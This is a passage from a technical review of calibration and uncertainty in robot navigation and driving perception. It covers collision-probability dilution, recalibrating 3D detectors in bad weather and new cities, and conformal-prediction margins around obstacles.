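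Cunen and colleagues instead propose using the probability of measuring a distance of 5.00 or more if the true distance were exactly 2.00, which is 22%. If operators used this method repeatedly on satellites that were barely going to collide, it would wrongly give more than 95% confidence in a miss only 5% of the time, however noisy the data. Lee and Lee (2025) also favour this approach in *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution*. They treat dilution and false confidence as separate problems and argue that the first can be prevented without solving the second.

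A diluted probability can still be calibrated. If cars park at random, two given cars will be adjacent as rarely as the calculation implies. But a diluted probability is a reason to collect more data, and it is a mistake to treat it as evidence that a particular path is clear. The covariances of Serfling and colleagues were too large for the real errors, so their planner's diluted probabilities were not even calibrated.

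Hejduk and colleagues, who work on collision avoidance for NASA, nevertheless recommend using the ordinary probability. They compared it with two stricter rules on about 11,000 past close approaches. Two days before the closest approach, the ordinary probability would have triggered 48 manoeuvres. The first stricter rule, which shrinks the covariance until the probability reaches its maximum and then applies the same limit, would have triggered 95. The second, which requires the 95% uncertainty ellipse to stay clear of the collision zone, would have triggered 364. Manoeuvres carry risks of their own, and about 95% of possible collisions involve debris too small to track, so satellite operators already accept most of the risk.

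These reasons are weaker for a robot on the ground, because it can usually slow down without much trouble and measure again within a fraction of a second. In the example with the obstacle 1.5 m away, the maximum-probability rule would give 26% for any standard deviation of 1.4 m or more, so a planner with a 5% limit would reject the path. However, the rule would also make the robot more overcautious in crowds.

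### When larger covariances help

Engineers may enlarge covariances as a precaution, and in some cases it works. Baral (2026), in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, simulated a robot crossing the path of one moving obstacle. One module estimates the obstacle's position and another its speed, with standard deviations of 0.30 m and 0.20 m/s. Both are calibrated, but their errors have a correlation ρ. After H seconds, the variance of the predicted position is

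σ² = 0.30² + H² × 0.20² + 2Hρ × 0.30 × 0.20

A planner that receives only the two separate variances has to omit the last term or use an assumed value for it. For a prediction 3 seconds ahead, omitting it gives a standard deviation of 0.67 m, but the correct value is 0.88 m if ρ is 0.9 and 0.35 m if ρ is −0.9.

| Correlation | Covariance used | Share of positions in the 95% interval | Collisions per 10,000 runs | Average steps spent stopped |
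|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Correlation ignored (too small) | 86.5% | 39.7 | 12.4 |
| 0.9 | Correct | 95.0% | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| −0.9 | Correlation ignored (too large) | 99.98% | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| −0.9 | Correct | 95.0% | 164.0 | 6.7 |

When the correlation was negative, the robot had about 99% fewer collisions with the excessive covariance than with the correct one, but its stops were longer. The correct covariance let the robot take more of the risk that its 5% limit allows.

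Baral's errors were too small to cause dilution. An obstacle collides with the robot if it is within 0.30 m of the robot's path as the robot passes. For an obstacle expected exactly on the path, a standard deviation of 0.67 m gives a computed risk of 35%, and the risk would fall below 5% only if the standard deviation exceeded about 4.8 m.

The underconfident predictions of Serfling and colleagues go well past this kind of limit. The variance grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, or about 1,470 over 40 steps. From an initial variance of 0.05 m², the standard deviation grows in 2 seconds from 0.22 m to 8.6 m, more than the width of the corridor. Their formula gives a risk below 5% from just over one second ahead, even for a pedestrian expected exactly where the robot will be.

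At shorter range, the same covariances make the planner more cautious. For a pedestrian expected to be 0.8 m to the side in half a second, the computed risk is about 12%, compared with practically zero for a standard deviation of 0.1 m. This may be why the robot still did well when only the prediction was underconfident. The same multiplier can make a planner too cautious about the next half second and cause it to miss collision risks in the half second after that, so it is not a safe default.

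### Other explanations for the failures

Dilution, though real, is not shown by this experiment to have caused the drop from 95% to 67%. The success rate depended mainly on localisation. When pedestrian prediction was overconfident, making localisation underconfident lowered success even more, from 88% to 47%. Dilution from two overly large covariances cannot explain that result, because the predicted distributions of pedestrian positions were very narrow.

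One possible cause is that the robot's position estimate became less accurate. The localisation program keeps many guesses of the robot's position and moves each one with random noise. Serfling and colleagues made localisation underconfident by doubling the settings for this noise. That scatters the guesses, which can increase the real error as well as the reported covariance, especially in a corridor without landmarks. But with the same settings, the success rate was still 98% or more in the sparsest scene, so poor localisation cannot be the whole cause. Crowds could make localisation worse, because people can hide whatever a robot uses to find its position, as *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* notes.

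The risk formula may also have contributed. As published, it draws random points only from the area that the sampled paths cover, plus 0.4 m on each side. For the next step, this area is hardly larger than the robot's assumed footprint. If the robot's position is uncertain, the formula gives points inside the area less weight but ignores the points outside it where the robot might also be. If a pedestrian stands 0.6 m to the side and the robot's position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the correct risk of an overlap with the footprint is about 19%, but the formula gives practically zero.

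If the software follows this formula, extra localisation uncertainty will almost always lower the computed risk for the next step. This fits the results, in which underconfident localisation lowered the mean predicted risk in all six comparisons (three scenes, each with two prediction settings).

The risk limit is also unclear. Serfling and colleagues set a threshold σ of 0.95. Their constraint limits the collision probability to at most 1 − σ, which is 5% (the same limit that Trevisan and colleagues use), but their rejection rule discards a path only if its collision probability exceeds σ, which is 95%.

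This matters for the dilution argument because, at the initial variance of the underconfident predictions, even a pedestrian expected exactly at the robot's position has a computed risk of at most 86%. With a 95% limit, the planner could not have rejected any path because of a single pedestrian, so the failures could not have come from risks falling below the limit. Only the penalty in the planner's objective would have kept the robot away from people.

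The experiment also gives little support to the claim that overconfidence is harmful. In the densest scene, the robot succeeded in 88% of runs with both inputs overconfident and 78% with the default settings. This difference is about twice its standard error, so chance could explain it, but the middle scene shows the same pattern (99% against 91%). With overconfident inputs, the robot was in collision for a larger share of time steps than with the default settings in the densest scene (4.8% against 4.2%) and a smaller share in the middle one (3.1% against 3.5%).

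### Two definitions of a collision

The largest problem with the risk scores is that the planner and the evaluation define a collision differently. The planner computes the probability that a pedestrian's centre is inside a square with 0.8 m sides, centred on the robot. The evaluation counts a collision whenever the pedestrian's centre is inside a circle of radius 0.8 m around the robot's centre. The square lies entirely inside this circle and has less than a third of its area, although Serfling and colleagues describe it as a conservative overestimate of the collision region.

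Suppose a pedestrian stands 0.6 m to the side, exactly where the predictor expects. If the covariances are very small, the planner correctly computes a risk of almost zero for the square, but the evaluation still records a collision. Even perfect covariances would therefore look overconfident in this test. This probably explains many of the extremely low risks that led to the log loss of 1.04.

The mismatch may explain the entire gap in the third row of the results table. If pedestrians' positions were spread evenly over the circle, they would be inside the square in 4.1% × 0.32, or 1.3%, of time steps. The planner computed the risk of that event, and its mean prediction was 1.59%, slightly too high, as one would expect from underconfident prediction. Under the same assumption, the mismatch alone can't explain the gaps of more than 50 in the overconfident rows.

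Trevisan and colleagues avoid this mismatch by computing the risk for a circle whose radius is the full sum of the robot's and pedestrian's radii. They count a run as successful only if the robot reaches its goal without hitting anyone. Their planner succeeded in 98% of runs with 12 pedestrians, but this can't be compared with the success rates of Serfling and colleagues, which include runs with collisions.

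The time scale also differs. Serfling and colleagues score only the risk for the next 0.05 seconds, in which the robot can move at most 5 cm. The score therefore mainly tests whether the planner detects a collision that is happening or imminent. The planner chooses paths using risks up to 2 seconds ahead, but those beyond the first 0.05 seconds remain untested. They are harder to score because the robot replans at every step and rarely follows a path to its end.

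A probability and the outcomes used to check it must refer to the same collision zone and the same moment. Otherwise a low score may come from mismatched definitions, and an engineer who responds by enlarging the covariances would be correcting the wrong thing. Baral recommends recording all modules' errors at the same moments and calibrating the final collision risk as well as the separate inputs. For the robot in the corridor, that would mean computing the risk for the 0.8 m circle, then comparing it with recorded distances at several prediction horizons, including those from failed runs.

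## Rain, snow and a new city: recalibrated 3D detectors outside their validation data

Engineers fit a recalibration on labelled validation data, which usually come from the same places and weather as the training data. The vehicle then drives in other cities and seasons, with software that changes between releases. The fit may stop holding because objects become more or less common, because they look different, or because the detector passes on a different selection of boxes. (A robot can also change its own data by acting differently, which matters for the error bounds in the next section.)

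### How a good fit stops holding

Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on validation data in which half of the candidate boxes contain a pedestrian, so the image multiplies the odds by 9. The vehicle then moves to roads where only 5% of the boxes contain one, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. If pedestrians and empty boxes look the same as before, the new odds are 9/19, a probability of 0.32. A score of 0.99 now corresponds to a probability of 0.84, and a score of 0.5 to 0.05. The reverse shift, such as from motorways to school gates, makes the detector underconfident by the same factor.

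*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) deals with this case, which researchers call label shift. A program can estimate the new frequency from unlabelled data after deployment and then correct every score. The simplest version compares average scores. Suppose the validation scores averaged 0.8 for pedestrians and 0.2 for other boxes. If all boxes on the new roads average 0.23, pedestrians must make up 5% of them, since 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. The correction then subtracts log 19, about 2.9, from the log-odds of every score. The calculation assumes that false boxes also look the same as before, but they come from things like bushes, signs and shadows, which differ between a motorway and a town.

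A change in appearance needs a different correction. The network in the earlier example gives a score of 0.9 both by day and at night, but it is right on 95% of the daytime images and 70% of the night images. If 90% of the validation images were taken by day, a correction fitted to the score alone changes 0.9 to 0.925. At night, the corrected score implies an error rate of 7.5%, but the actual rate is 30%.

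An engineer who expects half of the driving to be at night can count each night image in the validation set five times and each daytime image 0.56 times. The corrected score is then 0.825, the right average for that mix. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models that grade answers, gives the conditions for such weighting. The same input must have the same chance of each label in validation and in use, and the validation data must cover the inputs that occur in use. If the validation set contains no snow, weighting can't correct the scores for snow. The resulting calibration error can be large. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit classifier had an ECE of 1.5% on the collections used to calibrate it and 16.2% on another collection of digits.

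A software change can undo a detector's calibration even if its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes a calibrated score of 0.8. Eighty are correct, two on each of 40 people, and the other 20 are false detections with no duplicates. If a software update then removes duplicates, 40 correct boxes and 20 false ones remain, so precision falls from 80% to 67% while the scores stay at 0.8.

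*From Black-box to White-box* measured this effect with RetinaNet, a detector trained with focal loss. The duplicate-removal step discards a box if its IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds a limit. RetinaNet's D-ECE for people was 20.9% with the limit at 0.5, 3.4% at 0.75 and 21.8% at 0.9, although the network was the same each time. An engineer who changes this limit therefore needs to fit the recalibration again.

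Raising the minimum score is less harmful in principle, because dropping low-scoring boxes does not change how often a box scored 0.8 is right. But a single temperature is fitted to all the boxes together, so if most of them scored below 0.3, the correction may be poor for boxes above a new threshold of 0.6.

### Image classifiers under 80 distortions

A network that makes more mistakes in fog can still be calibrated, provided its scores fall as much as its accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large test of whether scores do this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the test images at five strengths each. They fitted temperatures on undistorted images only.

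They compared temperature scaling with two methods that average several outputs. Dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off. The ensemble here averages the scores of ten networks trained from different random starting values. The table gives the ECE over all the distorted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
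|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removed about 60% of the median error but less than 40% of the error at the 75th percentile. The ensemble did much better on the harder distortions. Its members tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their average score is appropriately lower on the unfamiliar images. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but they still need five times the computation of one.

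Recalibration can also make calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to predict clicks on advertisements, then replaced some of its input values at random. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3% and slightly worsened the Brier score. This could have happened if the network was underconfident on the validation data, because temperature scaling would then have raised its scores.

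In a newer study, Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration helped recent image classifiers under mild corruption, but the benefit shrank quickly as the corruption grew. Under severe corruption, some recalibrated networks were worse calibrated than uncorrected ones, probably for the same reason. Many of these classifiers are underconfident on clean images, so recalibration raises their scores, and the raised scores are too high once corruption lowers accuracy.

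The choice of network also affects calibration on shifted data. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration decays more slowly under corruption in vision transformers and MLP-Mixers than in other families. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones on shifted images but worse calibrated on ordinary ones. Ovadia and colleagues, who compared methods applied to the same kind of network, had warned that good calibration on ordinary data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Minderer and colleagues compared architectures and found that those best calibrated on ordinary images were also the best calibrated on shifted ones.

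*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared many calibration methods on eight tasks with natural shifts. Recent methods designed for shift did not necessarily beat simpler recalibration, and methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on data without shift. The most robust corrections were fitted on validation data with a small number of unrelated images added.

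### 3D detectors in simulated snow and fog

For *Query2Uncertainty*, researchers at RWTH Aachen University ran a similar test on 3D detectors for driving. They trained one detector on images from six cameras and another on lidar scans, using the ten object classes of nuScenes. They fitted corrections on 40% of the validation set and tested them on the other 60%. A detection was correct if its centre was within 2 m of the labelled object's centre. The researchers computed D-ECE for each class and averaged the results, so a rare class counted as much as cars. They also averaged over 12 minimum score thresholds between 0.05 and 0.60.

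The shifted tests used MultiCorrupt, a collection of ten simulated weather effects and sensor faults, on the nuScenes validation scenes. The lidar results cover snow, fog, motion blur, missing beams, missing points and a misaligned sensor. The camera results cover snow, fog, motion blur, excess brightness and darkness. Each corruption has three strengths, and the table gives the average D-ECE.

| Correction | Lidar, ordinary | Lidar, corrupted | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted |
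|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 22.5% | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Platt scaling, shared by all classes | 10.1% | 15.8% | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Temperature scaling, per class | 7.8% | 13.4% | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Platt scaling, per class | 2.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Isotonic regression, per class | 1.9% | 7.1% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Density-aware Platt scaling, per class | 2.2% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Density-aware isotonic regression, per class | 1.8% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 7.2% |

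Fitting a separate correction for each class mattered more than any other choice. Temperature scaling was clearly worse than Platt scaling when both were fitted separately for each class, probably because it has no shift term.

*Query2Uncertainty* describes recalibrated detectors under corruption as close to the uncalibrated model. This is true of the camera detector with a shared correction (12.1% error against 13.0%), but class-wise corrections did much better. For lidar, class-wise Platt scaling removed 85% of the error on ordinary data and 69% under corruption. The paper may instead be comparing recalibrated detectors under corruption with uncalibrated ones on ordinary data. Those errors are similar for the camera detector (8.0% against 8.6%) but not for lidar (7.0% against 15.5%).

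The engineer should keep the recalibration but not rely on the error measured during validation. A lidar detector that passed validation with a D-ECE of 2.3% has three times that error when its input is corrupted, and the downstream fusion step or planner receives no signal that the error has changed.

Corrections to the predicted variances held up less well. For lidar, class-wise temperature scaling cut the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the intervals for an object's position from 4.7 to 1.5 percentage points on ordinary data, but only from 6.4 to 5.3 points under corruption. A Kalman filter that takes its measurement noise from these variances would therefore lose most of the benefit of the correction in bad conditions.

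Ensembles, the best method in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, did not help here even on ordinary data. An ensemble of six lidar networks had a D-ECE of 16.0%, slightly worse than one uncorrected network, and average precision fell from 54.5% to 50.8%. Unlike classifiers, detectors produce separate boxes that software must match before averaging their scores. In crowded scenes, this matching merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones.

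### Correcting by familiarity

Ordinary recalibration treats two detections with the same class and score alike, even if one is a clear view of a car and the other a blur in the snow. The density-aware method in *Query2Uncertainty* also considers how much a detection resembles the training data. The detector represents each candidate object as a query, a vector of 256 numbers from which it predicts the class and box. The method works as follows:

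1. Run the detector on the training data and save the queries of all correct detections.
2. For each class, fit a density model, which gives high values where these queries are common.
3. Record the mean and standard deviation of the log-density on the calibration data.
4. For each new detection, compute z, the number of standard deviations between its log-density and that mean.
5. Multiply the scale and the shift of Platt scaling by factors of the form 1 + 0.2 × tanh(s·z), where s is a sensitivity fitted on the calibration data.

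Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the factors stay between 0.8 and 1.2. Without the shift, they can lower a score of 0.90 no further than 0.85.

This reduced the error under corruption only slightly compared with ordinary class-wise Platt scaling, from 7.0% to 6.8% for lidar and from 8.0% to 7.8% for the camera. A likely reason is that the method learns its sensitivity from ordinary data, where an unfamiliar query usually means an unusual object and not a snow-covered sensor. The narrow range of the factors is not the main reason, because doubling it also gave 6.8% for lidar.

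The camera's average gain came entirely from darkness, where the error fell from 8.9% to 7.0%. In the other four conditions, the density-aware version was slightly worse. For lidar in snow, it raised the error from 7.2% to 7.4% with Platt scaling and from 7.4% to 9.0% with isotonic regression. The results have no standard errors, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

The density model also adds about 9 milliseconds per batch of 300 queries on a data-centre graphics processor. A simpler model takes 0.6 milliseconds, but its lidar error was 7.0%, so almost all of the improvement is lost.

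The method improved the predicted variances more. For lidar under corruption, the gap in the position intervals fell from 5.3 to 4.0 points. The method also did well when the researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. D-ECE was 10.1% without correction, 6.3% with class-wise Platt scaling, 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with density-aware isotonic regression. It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the change of city, because there is no comparable figure for unseen Boston scenes.

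The corrections that Feng and colleagues fitted on one driving dataset also helped on another, but a correction fitted on different data can do harm, as it did with D-DETR.

### Real weather

Simulated corruption changes how a recorded scene looks but not the traffic in it. Real snow also brings people in hoods, snow-covered cars, and fewer cyclists. The MultiCorrupt tests therefore mostly cover changes in appearance and provide little evidence about changes in how often each type of object occurs.

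Two studies from November 2026 used photographs of real bad weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from Berkeley DeepDrive and tested them on ACDC, a collection of street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They did not recalibrate the detectors' scores.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
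|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2% | 24.4% | 28.4% | 23.7% | 25.6% |
| DETR | 43.8% | 53.1% | 54.8% | 53.9% | 57.9% |

Faster R-CNN and DETR had a higher ECE in every kind of bad weather. Part of the increase may come from the change of dataset, since the clear and bad-weather images differ in more than the weather. DETR was also a weak detector in this study, with a mean average precision of 0.28 on clear days compared with 0.68 for YOLO11m, so its results may not hold for well-trained versions.

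YOLO11m's low ECE figures could mask overconfidence in its high-scoring boxes. At night, its mean average precision fell by more than half, yet its ECE improved. YOLO detectors can output many boxes with scores near zero, nearly all of them false. If 95 of 100 boxes are like this and the other five have scores that are 0.3 too high, the ECE is only about 1.5%, but a planner that uses only the high-scoring boxes would receive badly overconfident scores.

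The average is also a poor measure of calibration for rare objects. The night images contain 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m found 60% of the cars and 5 of the 22 trucks. Trucks make up less than 1% of the labelled objects at night, so they hardly affect the pooled ECE.

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested an unchanged YOLO detector in real weather. They set a minimum score on clear days, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% with the same minimum score. Choosing a new minimum for each night condition met the target again, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. One reason for so many false alarms is that the detector produces no matching box at any score for 11% to 18% of objects, so the minimum score can exclude few of the others without exceeding the 20% target.

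They also trained a model to estimate the probability that each box is real, using 21,831 labelled driving images. On other images from the same collection, its ECE was only 0.11 percentage points. But in fog images from another collection, 17% of the boxes with an estimated probability near 9.1% were real. The estimates for those boxes were too low by almost half, so a planner using them would have underestimated the chance that something was in the way. Fog does not always make a detector overconfident, and lowering all scores in bad weather would have made this error worse.

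Taylor and colleagues, summarizing work by Kuzucu and colleagues, report that isotonic regression also reduced calibration error on Cityscapes street images with artificial fog. The error, measured in a way that takes box position into account, fell from 18.5% to 10.0%. The boxes remained less accurate in fog, and correcting the scores cannot fix that.

None of these studies follows a fleet in service, where the mix of weather, places and software versions changes from week to week.

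### Noticing drift without labels

A vehicle in use has no labels, so it cannot compute its own ECE, but it can still detect changes in its inputs. In *Query2Uncertainty*, the density of the queries fell steadily as the researchers brightened the camera images. A fleet operator could monitor this density and raise an alarm when it leaves its usual range.

Such an alarm is not enough to determine how to correct the scores. In the earlier example, the average score fell from 0.5 to 0.23 because pedestrians had become rare, and a score of 0.9 had to come down to 0.32. But fog could produce the same average by lowering pedestrians' scores, even if pedestrians were as common as before. The scores would then be too low on average and need to go up. The two situations can produce exactly the same unlabelled scores, so a program that assumes the wrong one will adjust them in the wrong direction.

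*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for prediction sets, which list the classes a network cannot rule out. A method that uses no labels may be justified if the engineer has verified what kind of shift is present. If any kind of shift is possible, a labelled sample from the new setting can provide reliable new thresholds, while unlabelled inputs can only show that the data have shifted.

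Methods that estimate accuracy from the network's own scores face the same difficulty. Taylor and colleagues estimate the number of false alarms by adding up 1 − p over all the boxes they keep, where p is the estimated probability that a box is real. Ten boxes at 0.9 give one expected false alarm. The sum is right only if p is calibrated, and after a shift it may not be. Each of the fog boxes near 9.1% adds 0.91 to the estimate, when the correct figure is 0.83.

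*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Guillory and colleagues that accuracy estimates based on confidence get worse under natural shifts. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no labels for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, but its reliability depends on the accuracy estimate the engineer supplies.

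A small labelled sample from the new conditions is therefore safer, and it need not be expensive. Feng and colleagues needed only 1% of the nuScenes data to refit their corrections. With 100 labelled boxes scored near 0.9, the share that are correct can be estimated with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall to 70% but not to 87%.

A car can collect some labels itself, because a shape that is unclear at 60 m is usually clear at 10 m. But these labels leave out objects that the car never detected or never approached. Each rare class also needs its own labelled boxes in each condition, and even ACDC, a dataset made for bad weather, has only 57 buses at night.

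## Error bounds instead of scores: conformal prediction in robot navigation

Unlike recalibration, conformal prediction leaves a network's output unchanged and adds a margin wide enough to cover most of the network's past errors. The planner treats everything inside the margin as occupied, so it needs no probability from the network. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s.

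### From held-out errors to a bound

Suppose an engineer wants boxes that contain the whole obstacle 90% of the time. They run the detector on 99 held-out obstacles, record how far each one sticks out of its predicted box, and take the 90th smallest error, say 0.40 m. The software then moves every side of each new box outwards by 0.40 m.

The guarantee follows from counting. With the unknown error of the next box, there are 100 errors. If the new one is equally likely to have any rank among them, it is one of the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%, and then it is at most 0.40 m. For n recorded errors and an allowed failure rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

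k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For 99% coverage, k is 99 and the bound is the largest recorded error. For 99.9%, k is 100, but the engineer has recorded only 99 errors, so the only valid bound is infinite.

This assumes exchangeability, which means that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The assumption holds if the engineer draws all of them at random from the same streets, weather and traffic. If the 99 old errors come from summer and the new one from a snowstorm, it fails because the new error is more likely to be among the largest.

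Conformal prediction does not require calibrated scores or Gaussian errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that the method can also use a network's predicted standard deviations. The engineer divides each error by its predicted standard deviation and takes the quantile of these ratios. If the errors are Gaussian with a true standard deviation of 1 m but the network predicts 0.32 m, the 90% quantile is about 5.14 and the margin is 5.14 × 0.32 m, or about 1.64 m. A correct prediction of 1 m would give the same margin. But if the predictions are unrelated to the real errors, the margins will be too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones, even though 90% coverage still holds on average.

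That average also runs over all the sets of 99 errors the engineer might have collected. For about one set in twenty, the real coverage is below 85%.

### Enlarging chairs for a walking robot

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to steer a four-legged robot through rooms full of chairs. Mei, Dixit and colleagues extended the work in a longer paper of the same name.

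A robot's planner affects the errors its detector makes. Suppose an engineer records errors while the robot passes close to chairs, then enlarges the detector's bounding boxes to account for those errors. The robot now stays farther from the chairs and sees them from other angles, where the detector may do worse. Because enlarging the boxes changed the robot's path, the new errors are not exchangeable with the recorded ones.

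Mei and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on whole rooms instead of single images:

1. Simulate 400 rooms of 8 × 8 m, each with one to five chairs in random places.
2. In each room, run the detector from a fixed set of positions that the planner can use.
3. Find the smallest margin that makes the boxes enclose all visible parts of the chairs from every one of these positions. This is the room's error.
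4. Use a quantile of the 400 room errors as the margin in new rooms.

A room's error is the largest error at any position in it, so it doesn't depend on the route, and only the rooms have to be exchangeable. The researchers allowed failures in 15% of rooms and wanted to be 99% certain that the margin computed from their particular set of 400 rooms would meet that limit. Their formula therefore uses about the 357th smallest error instead of the 341st, which gave a margin of 0.75 m.

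With this margin, a chair 0.6 m wide blocks a width of 2.1 m. The robot can still get through because the software keeps a place marked as occupied only if it is inside the enlarged boxes of every view so far. If the margin is large enough for the room, each view's boxes contain the chairs, and so does their overlap. Ten copies of one frame leave the overlap unchanged, whereas multiplying scores would count the same evidence ten times. But if the boxes from one view don't cover a chair leg, the software treats the leg as free space for the rest of the run.

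In simulated tests in new rooms, the robot never hit a chair and reached its goal in 90% of runs. The software wrongly marked part of a chair as free space in 7% of runs, within the 15% limit. Mei and colleagues also tried enlarging each box in proportion to 1 minus its score. The robot then reached its goal in 97% of runs but collided in 3%, and the software marked part of a chair as free space in 67%. This rule barely enlarges boxes with high scores, so overconfident scores make the margins too small.

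The paper tests the planner's effect by varying how strongly the planner favours getting closer to the goal. It also compares its method with one that limits the average failure rate over all rooms and positions, which gave a margin of only 0.05 m.

| Calibration | Weight on remaining distance | Collisions | Runs with part of a chair marked free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 1 | 14% | 54% |
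| Average over positions | 10 | 2% | 64% |
| Worst position in each room | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Worst position in each room | 10 | 0% | 2% |

With about 100 rooms per row, the fall in collisions from 14% to 2% is too large to be chance. Changing one planner setting can therefore greatly affect the averaging method's safety, and here it happened to help. The rise from 54% to 64% could be chance.

Most of the gap between the two methods probably comes from how failures are counted rather than from the planner. The averaging method allows 15% of single views to fail, but the test counts a run as failed if any view fails. With ten independent views per run, 80% of runs would contain a failure even without any shift.

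### Tests with a real robot

Mei and colleagues then tested the robot in 30 physical rooms with a margin of 0.73 m. It collided in three of them (10%), compared with half for the averaging method. With so few rooms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, so the result is consistent with the 15% limit but does not confirm it. The reported reduction in misdetections implies that the software marked part of a chair as free space in only two rooms, so at least one collision had another cause. A bound on detection errors cannot prevent such collisions.

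The physical rooms contained four to eight chairs, sometimes arranged to leave narrow passages. The simulated rooms had at most five chairs, placed at random. Strictly speaking, the two sets are not exchangeable, so the guarantee doesn't cover the physical rooms.

In another 15 rooms, the robot walked at 1.5 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s. It collided in three of them (20%) and reached its goal in 53%. The collision rate is above the 15% limit, but if the true rate were exactly 15%, three or more collisions in 15 rooms would still happen about 40% of the time.

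### Margins too wide to drive with

When Mei and colleagues rotated the chairs at random, the margin grew to 1.10 m because boxes aligned with the walls fit rotated chairs badly. The robot often got stuck. With the same 15% limit, replacing the boxes with a network that predicts the occupied area in detail raised the share of runs that reached the goal by at least 40%, still without collisions.

*KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) calibrates margins around the walls of narrow tunnels, where there is even less room, for vehicles navigating through smoke. Kim and Kim point out that some planners respond to a blocked route by lowering the confidence level or turning the margin into a penalty, so the region the robot avoids is no longer the one with the guarantee. Their system keeps the margin and removes the planner's additional safety buffer, but checks that the vehicle can always brake before the margin.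 In 189 pairs of simulated flights, it entered the margin in 8 flights, compared with 27 for a standard planner. It reached the goal in 132 flights, compared with 126, a difference that chance could explain. All the standard planner's flights that ran out of time had stalled.

Unlike probability dilution, this failure is visible. If a planner treats the margin as impassable, a larger margin never leads it to rate a path as safer.

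### Coverage on average and in each situation

A 90% guarantee on average coverage allows large differences between conditions. If coverage is 95% by day and 70% at night, and a fifth of the driving is at night, the average is 90%. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input unless its bounds are too wide to be informative. It is possible to guarantee coverage for each of a limited number of groups.

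*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) bounds errors in a robot's predicted motion instead of errors in detection. In the paper's simulation, the robot's motion model is right on normal ground, but on slippery ground the robot picks up speed faster than the model predicts. The paper's method, OCULAR, turns the camera image into a labelled map of the ground ahead and compresses the map into six numbers. A decision tree uses these numbers, along with the robot's speed and planned acceleration, to sort situations into groups with similar errors. OCULAR then calculates a separate bound for each group from errors that were not used to build the tree.

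The table gives results for four maps, with a target of 90%. OCULAR used no data from the map it was tested on, while the single bound did.

| Method | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Runs without collision that reached all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6% | 0–33% |
| One bound for all situations | 100% | 62–72% | 0% |
| One bound per group (OCULAR) | about 91% | 91–94% | 100% |

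The single bound was too small where the robot slipped and far too large elsewhere. With this bound, every candidate path appeared to hit something, so the planner could no longer distinguish good paths from bad ones and the robot drove towards the goal regardless of obstacles.

OCULAR's guarantee covers only the next step, which lasts 0.05 seconds in this test, but the planner looks nine steps ahead. The later steps have no camera image yet, so the program estimates from its map what the camera would show and passes the enlarged covariance from one step to the next. Marques and Berenson call this a heuristic and do not claim safety over several steps. If each step had a valid 90% bound and the errors were independent, all nine bounds would hold only 39% of the time. To guarantee 90% coverage for the whole path regardless of how the errors are related, the failure rate per step would have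 to be about 1.1%, which requires wider bounds. The method also assumes that the robot knows its position and recognises every obstacle it can see.

Kim and Kim's guarantee is similarly limited because it applies to single cells of the map, not to a whole flight. The vehicle may also meet large errors more often than a random sample of cells would suggest, because the planner looks for gaps to fly through, and some gaps exist only because the map shows a wall too far away. Dixit and colleagues' room-level calibration is stricter on both points, since one bad view anywhere in a room makes the whole room count as a failure.

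### Objects without a box

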